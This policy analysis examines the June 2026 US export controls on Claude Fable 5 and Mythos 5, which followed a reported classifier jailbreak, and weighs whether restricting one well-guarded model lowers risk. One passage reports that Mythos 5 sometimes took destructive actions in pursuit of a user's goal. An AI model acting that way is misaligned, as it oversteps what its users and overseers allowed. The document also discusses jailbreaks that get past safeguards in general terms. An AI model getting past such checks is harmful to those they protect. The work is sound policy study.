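# Restricting the safest version of a dangerous AI capability when others remain available

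## What "the safest version" and "available elsewhere" mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, summarise case law and plan laboratory experiments, and without safeguards they can also help someone break into a computer network. A government that wants to keep this hacking ability from attackers can restrict the models that have it. But several companies sell models of roughly similar capability with safeguards of very different strength, so a restriction can apply to the best-guarded model and leave the others on the market.

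On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. On 12 June the US government put the model under export controls after learning of a way around those safeguards. Users had lost access by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the controls lasted until 30 June. Rival models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, remained available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the ability that had caused the alarm was widely available from other models. That claim can mean at least three things, and it can be true in one sense but false in another.

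### Why governments treat frontier models as a security matter

Cyberattacks are the main reason. Many depend on a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the programmers never intended, and an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take rare skill and a lot of time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research prepared with help from more than 100 experts, found that AI models were getting better at discovering vulnerabilities, and that developers increasingly reported that attackers, some with ties to states, were using their products. It cautioned that AI had mostly made known kinds of attack faster or larger, and that a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

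That synthesis appeared in February 2026. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* recounts that in April, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The programme for this limited release, Project Glasswing, is meant to let defenders repair important software first.

The US government formally addressed the concern on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, President Trump told the National Security Agency to use a classified testing process to decide how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and under the order it cannot be interpreted as a licensing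 requirement. The definition depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, not on its biological capabilities or the quality of its safeguards.

The second worry is that a model might help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as an internet search. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build weapons. It is much less clear whether models with such scores would help someone build a real weapon. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, while a later one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. An attacker would still have to get materials and do difficult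 laboratory work. Researchers cannot simply test the dangerous procedure itself, partly for legal reasons, so the public evidence is thinner for biology than for cyberattacks.

Both fields are dual use. A security engineer who asks a model to find a program's flaws in order to fix them may type exactly what an attacker would type, and the answer to a virologist's question about how a virus changes can help develop a therapy or a weapon. Any block that stops attackers therefore stops some defenders and researchers too. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security.

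### Closed models, open-weight models and safeguards

How much control anyone has over a model depends on how its developer distributes it. With a closed model, users send requests to a service run by the developer or a hosting company, which can monitor use, block requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone, including an attacker, can then download the model, modify it and run it offline without oversight, and nobody can recall it.

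Open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones. Capability lag is the time one group of models takes to reach a level another group has already reached. A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put it at less than a year for open-weight models. That figure is an average over many abilities, and the lag may differ between them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, reported that some open-weight models were closing in on frontier systems in cyber tests, but that closed models were still the most skilled at exploitation. Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

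Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, check who their users are, and search usage records for signs of abuse. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, which may be hardly dangerous, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of behaviours.

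No developer has made a model that resists every jailbreak. Harris and Cho note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. How well a model is guarded therefore depends on how much effort a jailbreak takes to find, how much it unlocks, and how soon the developer notices it, rather than on whether one exists.

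### One model, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public report on pre-release testing, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model with the same weights. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing, and it planned separate access for selected biology researchers.

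The extra safeguards are mostly classifiers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers in place of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. At launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, a Fable 5 user got essentially the performance of Mythos 5. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also block many requests that are probably innocent. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The margin matters for the dispute because a jailbreak can get a blocked request answered, and so count as a breach, without producing anything harmful.

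With this design, the danger from Fable 5 depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards hold. If they hold, an attacker who asks Fable 5 for help with an intrusion gets a response from Opus 4.8, which he could have used anyway. This is why Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. If the safeguards fail completely, he gets Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak gives him some of Mythos 5's additional capability, and outsiders may find it hard to tell how much.

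Even the fallback, Opus 4.8, is less harmless than some accounts suggested. In Anthropic's own tests, it sometimes wrote working exploits, though far less often than Mythos 5. Axios' launch report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

### Three readings of "available elsewhere"

On the narrowest reading, "available elsewhere" means that other models can produce the particular answer that caused the alarm. Here that answer was a list of vulnerabilities in some software, with code showing how to exploit one of them. A tester can check this by giving other models the same task and comparing the results.

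In a more demanding sense, "available elsewhere" means that other models can match what the underlying model could do with its safeguards off. This requires comparing them with Mythos 5 across the full range of harmful tasks. Testers use sets of exploit-writing problems and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The answer can also change, since a capability that only one company has in June may be common by the following spring.

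On the remaining reading, "available elsewhere" means that other products are as easy to misuse in practice. This depends on a product's safeguards as well as its capability, because an attacker can use only the help he manages to get. A highly capable model that nobody can jailbreak may be less useful to him than a mediocre one that can be jailbroken easily.

Anthropic's own tests show that models can produce the same output while differing widely in capability. When the company repeated the disputed exploit demonstration that had caused the alarm, every other model it tried succeeded, including Opus 4.8, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the output was available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also asked its models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, succeeded in 88.4% of trials,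 while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%.

Both results come from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, but the Firefox figures deserve more trust. Anthropic ran the comparison of outputs when it wanted its product back on the market. It published the Firefox figures before the order, and they do not help its case, because a large lead makes any failure of the safeguards more serious (though a company also has commercial reasons to advertise a lead). The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates its processes, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but of little use for estimating the odds of breaking into an ordinary computer.

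In the same document, Anthropic wrote that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. These claims are consistent because the first is about output and the second is about capability. But someone who reads "other models can do this too" may easily think it applies to more than the task in the report.

The gap between those two claims also gives the government's side its best argument. Officials might accept that the disputed answer was harmless and still worry that, if one prompt got past the classifiers, a better one might bring out skills that no other model has. Anthropic replies that the technique was narrow and reached only routine defensive work. Which side is right depends on how well the safeguards hold under further attack, and running the original task on other models doesn't test that.

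*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides evidence on ease of misuse from outside the dispute. The team tried a standard set of jailbreaks on four leading models in July 2026. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, and none of the jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team concluded that people refused by one model could look for another that would help them. The tests measured how easily safeguards fail, not how much an attacker gains once they do. A weaker model may give an attacker little useful help.

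### The question in these terms

Restricting Fable 5 takes a capability away from everyone who would have used it, whether for good or harm. Some of them then switch to a substitute, which is another model or tool that can do the same task. This switch is called displacement. Whether total harm falls depends on how many attackers switch, how well the substitute serves their purpose, whether its operator can see what they are doing, and how much the restriction hinders defenders.

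Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that existing tools and models already create, while absolute risk is the total from a capability, whoever supplies it. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own product adds little, yet the total may still be more than a government should accept. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its first criterion, capability gain, is a marginal measure, since a jailbreak scores low if weaker and widely available models could do the same. The score of an unchanged jailbreak will therefore drop as rival models improve, even while absolute risk rises.

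The question is whether restricting the most heavily safeguarded model with a dangerous capability lowers absolute risk when substitutes match it in output, in capability or in ease of misuse. The answer may differ among the three. If other models match only the output, a restriction might still keep something valuable from an attacker who could have broken the safeguards. If a poorly safeguarded model matches the capability as well, a restriction seems likely to do little more than make attackers switch models.

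### What "safest" can mean

"Safest" is as ambiguous as "available elsewhere". For Fable 5, it refers to safeguards against misuse, and good evidence supports that description, with some qualifications. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in the tests by Timm and colleagues. Anthropic also disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during brief testing.

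A model can also be safe in the sense that it does what its developers and users intend, without deceiving them or acting recklessly on its own. Researchers call this alignment, and classifiers that screen users' requests do not make a model aligned. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 as about as aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and found that it sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Fable 5 has the same weights, so it presumably has much the same tendencies. For the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

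A model can also be safer because it is weaker. Haiku 4.5 without safeguards could probably do less damage in the wrong hands than Mythos 5, because it is less capable. By this standard Fable 5 was among the least safe models on sale, since the model behind its classifiers was one of the most capable in the world. An official who judges models by capability, as the June executive order does, will rank Fable 5 among the most dangerous, though it may well rank among the least dangerous when judged by what a member of the public can get it to do.

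## The 2026 US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. By 9 July Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale. Much of what the public knows about these weeks comes from unnamed officials and company sources, who contradict each other on some important points.

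### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Anthropic and the administration had also disagreed over who could use Mythos Preview, the restricted model that preceded Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

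Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of frontier models from all labs, but the government acted on only one company's models.

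Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. The 90-minute deadline probably left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw them, since it and the government later took more than two weeks to settle on a fix.

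Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Politico reporting cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for every user that evening.

### How a nationality rule switched off a model

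Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", but he did not order a shutdown. Breaking the rule could bring criminal and civil penalties. The quotation is from News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried it from Bloomberg.

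Lawyers call this instrument an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can send one privately to a single company. The licence requirement then applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

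The letter had such a wide effect because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the order also applied to people such as an engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

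Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two stated legal grounds for the order. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic already prohibited use from inside China, so if users obeyed that rule, most of the people who lost access were not the users the second ground targets. The order could still have stopped a Chinese operator who was hiding his location, which is presumably what officials had in mind.

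It is doubtful that Commerce had this power. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that authority now. The government's best reply is that foreign users could copy the model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak because BIS has previously held that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

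Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. No court ruled on the restrictions, so the government can try the same thing again. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the 2 June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and said that none was required. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce body, as the one that makes such assessments.

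### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5, but not on Fable 5, for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding of "significant progress". The approval covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

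Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because it could vet a list of organisations but not the public. For those four days, Fable 5's stronger safeguards did not get it better treatment than Mythos 5, and officials were in effect trusting known users more than they trusted classifiers.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did agree, its view is hard to reconcile with the emergency of 12 June, since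 Kessler said CAISI carries out the government's risk assessments. But this is Anthropic's account, and CAISI may have formed its view only after the order.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to lend staff to help with the testing. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and it opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. Apart from the classifier, most of what the government obtained concerned its relationship with Anthropic, and little of it made Fable 5 itself harder to misuse.

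### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He declined, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought Anthropic was inconsistent to call the bypass minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

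Sacks was relaying what he had heard in conversations, but the core of his account fits Anthropic's own, in which the company kept the model available and argued that the flaw was small. His argument has some force even if the flaw was small. Anthropic had said that a model this capable was too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. When a credible partner reports a breach, an official who cannot yet judge how serious it is may reasonably want the product paused before it is examined. The argument weakens the longer the pause lasts, and weakens further if the condition for ending it is impossible to meet. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

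Another official gave Axios a reason that depends much less on the jailbreak. He said the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. Any model at that level or above, he said, would have to go through the administration until the government's defences were ready. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official estimated that they could be ready within a few weeks.

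This is an argument for delay, and it counters the objection about rival models because it rests on the claim that they were not equivalent. It works only if Mythos 5 is well ahead of other models, attackers can reach its abilities through Fable 5, and defenders use the delay. There is little public evidence on whether defenders did. In his post announcing the end of the controls, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not mention whether agencies had finished securing their systems.

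The White House also acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, according to one person familiar with the matter cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. In Nolan's summary of the same outlet's reporting, the suspicion was that such a group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. If the group had jailbroken Fable 5, withdrawing it was a direct response. But withdrawal would not have helped if the group got into Mythos through a leak or a careless partner, as unauthorised outsiders had done in April, because Fable 5's safeguards were not involved. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Officials may have had classified evidence, but there is very little public evidence for the claim.

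### The critics' case

Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release anything if governments recalled models over findings like this. It later reported that weaker models had reproduced the results.

Amazon has not published its report. The main outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, and received a copy of the report from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the flaws in the test material were either already public or planted by the researchers, and that the behaviour they obtained was ordinary defensive work that security teams need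 every day. The account circulating at the time was very different. Mayer Brown, summarising press coverage, described a method that gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits.

Moussouris has the expertise to judge and did so under her own name, while most of the officials on the other side stayed anonymous. Still, Anthropic picked her as a reader, and nobody outside can check her description against the document. She also predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later blocked nearly all of it, but the extra false alarms in debugging suggest that she was right about the harm to defenders.

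Her view had wide support among security professionals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reported 54 signatories two days after the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter as saying that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories said that GPT-5.5, two other Claude models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 could also do what Amazon's researchers had shown. The number of signatories is good evidence of how defenders felt about losing the tool, but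 weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris noted, her colleagues had not yet read the report.

### Two claims about rival models

Anthropic and the letter's signatories argued that the ability to produce the output in Amazon's report was available elsewhere, whereas the official who spoke of a bar was referring to the full capability of Mythos.

Stamos used both senses. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel for security bugs. He meant this as a defence of Fable 5, and it is a good one as long as the safeguards hold. But in making it he granted the official's main premise, that the underlying model could do something the others could not. His defence also fits poorly with the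 letter's phrase "not uniquely good".

That left the two sides disagreeing mainly about how much one narrow bypass should lower confidence in the rest of the safeguards. Amazon's report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, could not settle this because it contained nothing close to the abilities that worried officials.

Moussouris also wrote that the other American models had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and had, or would soon have, almost all of its capabilities. She added that many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot reach, would catch up within months. If she is right about the American models, an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 could switch to one that was easier to misuse. An official could accept all of this and still think a delay of a few months was worthwhile.

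Some observers doubted that the dispute was about capability. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection between the order and that break.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

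OpenAI complied, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a preview to around 20 organisations. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

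During the 13-day preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing. That accurately describes the order, but it is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

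The episode counts against the idea that the administration was only punishing Anthropic. Officials had said that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through them, and the next such model did. But OpenAI was treated much more gently. It received a request, while Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties, and no existing customers lost access because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. This may be partly because OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before Fable 5 became unavailable. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic says it had also worked with the government for weeks before its launch.

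It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 had reached the bar. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploitation benchmark while generating about a third as much text. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not complete a full attack on its own. These results come from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the model as both powerful and safe. The benchmark comparison was also with Mythos Preview, the April model, rather than Mythos 5.

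The timing matters more to the question of substitutes than the exact ranking does. Mythos Preview had appeared in April, and by late June officials were putting a rival's model in the same class. If officials had kept Fable 5 offline through the summer and let GPT-5.6 launch normally, they would have been restricting only one of two products they considered similarly dangerous. They avoided this by extending the restriction to OpenAI, and for a few days at the end of June neither company's strongest model was open to the public.

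That approach can work while every frontier developer is American and willing to cooperate, or at least open to pressure. It did not restrict the models already on sale, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which the critics had named as substitutes. It would stop working if a foreign developer published a comparable open-weight model.

### Costs and unseen benefits

The June order's most awkward effect was on defenders. It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing lost their newest tool for at least two weeks, and many for longer. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when Fable 5 returned, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 remained restricted.

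Ordinary customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Politicians in France and Britain said the shutdown proved that relying on American AI was risky, and some called for home-grown alternatives. If customers act on that, some future demand will move to suppliers that Washington doesn't control, though so far the only evidence of this is politicians' speeches. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might also become less open with the government about what their models can do.

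News reports, letters and testimony establish the sequence of events quite well and identify people who lost something. They are less reliable on motive, because officials gave several reasons, mostly anonymously. Rasser (2026) uses these sources in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* to criticize the government for having no standard way to evaluate the risk and no remedy milder than emergency controls and private pressure. The record supports this criticism, which would hold even if the order had stopped a serious attack.

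This kind of evidence cannot show whether the order stopped an attack, because an attack that never happens leaves nothing to report. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. That would be expected whether the danger was small or the government acted in time. Even a measured drop in cyberattacks during those 18 days would prove little, since attacks rise and fall for many reasons. To credit the order with preventing harm, one would have to know whether would-be attackers gave up after 12 June, waited for Fable 5 to return or moved to another model.

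## Theory: when removing one of several suppliers lowers risk

Nobody counted the attackers who gave up, waited or switched models after 12 June, but it is still possible to work out how many would have had to give up for the order to reduce harm, and which facts that number depends on. Part of the reasoning comes from an older dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights.

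### Marginal and absolute risk

Critics of open-weight models warned in 2023 that these models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to make this argument more precise by asking about marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search.

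Kapoor and colleagues' procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

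The marginal risk varied a lot with the threat. Open image models added considerable risk, because users could adapt them to make sexual images of particular people and nobody could take the models back. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the judgment about software flaws is now mostly outdated. But it assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, and that assumption still matters. The June order undermined it by taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders.

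Policymakers soon took up the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended that policymakers "center their calculus around the *marginal risk*". Its baseline was the risk that society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines, rather than the risk from rival AI models. A jailbroken Fable 5 adds a great deal of risk compared with a search engine, as does each of its main competitors, but it may add much less compared with those competitors. The report therefore gives little support to the argument that a model is acceptable because others are just as dangerous, even though people who make that argument also use the phrase "marginal risk".

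Developers have not settled on a baseline either. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, their safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Researchers who quantify the risk tend to choose the first. For scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, for example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from an estimate of the risk with no significant use of AI, then adds the increase when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This measures the contribution of AI as a whole, but not what happens if a government withdraws one product and leaves the rest on sale.

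Older industries often regulate absolute risk directly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer can't get that limit relaxed by showing that a competitor's aircraft crash more often. AI has no comparable figure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but that comparing risk with a baseline can still be meaningful. This is a good reason to measure marginal risk, but it doesn't make marginal risk what people should care about. Some baselines are also hard to use. Williams and colleagues warn that a company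 will find it very difficult to evaluate a competitor's model accurately, or to be confident that its safeguards are weaker.

### A formula for displacement

Suppose a government withdraws model A and leaves a substitute, model B, on the market. Let n be the number of attackers who use A. Let qA be the chance that one of them gets past A's safeguards, and vA the harm he does if he succeeds. For model B, qB and vB have the same meanings. Let s be the share of A's attackers who switch to B after the withdrawal. Finally, let D be the extra harm that occurs because defenders have lost A. Then:

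Harm avoided = n(qA·vA − s·qB·vB) − D

The first term in the brackets is the harm an average attacker does with A, and the second is the harm he does after A is removed. If the result is negative, the restriction has increased harm.

The two cases below use invented numbers, not estimates for Fable 5 or its rivals. In both, B is much less capable than A, and B's safeguards nearly always fail.

| | A has strong safeguards | A has weak safeguards |
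|---|---|---|
| Attackers using A (n) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of getting past A's safeguards (qA) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Harm from a success with A (vA) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of getting past B's safeguards (qB) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm from a success with B (vB) | 4 | 4 |
| Share who switch (s) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Harm while A is on sale | 20 | 500 |
| Harm after A is withdrawn | 180 | 324 |
| Harm avoided, before subtracting D | −160 | 176 |

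With strong safeguards, only two of the hundred attackers succeed with A, and they do 20 units of harm in total. After the withdrawal, 50 attackers move to B, and 45 of them succeed, doing 180 units of harm. Harm rises by 160 units even though half the attackers give up and B is less than half as powerful as A. To keep harm from rising, no more than about one attacker in 18 could switch to B.

With weak safeguards, 50 attackers succeed with A and do 500 units of harm. If A is withdrawn, 90 attackers move to B and 81 succeed, but they do only 324 units of harm because B is a poorer tool. The withdrawal prevents 176 units of harm, and would still prevent 140 if every attacker switched.

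Most of the difference between the cases comes from qA, the strength of A's own safeguards. Anthropic's account of June resembles the first column. The view of the officials who feared that a better jailbreak would release the full abilities of Mythos 5 was closer to the second. The two sides could have agreed completely about B and still disagreed about the order.

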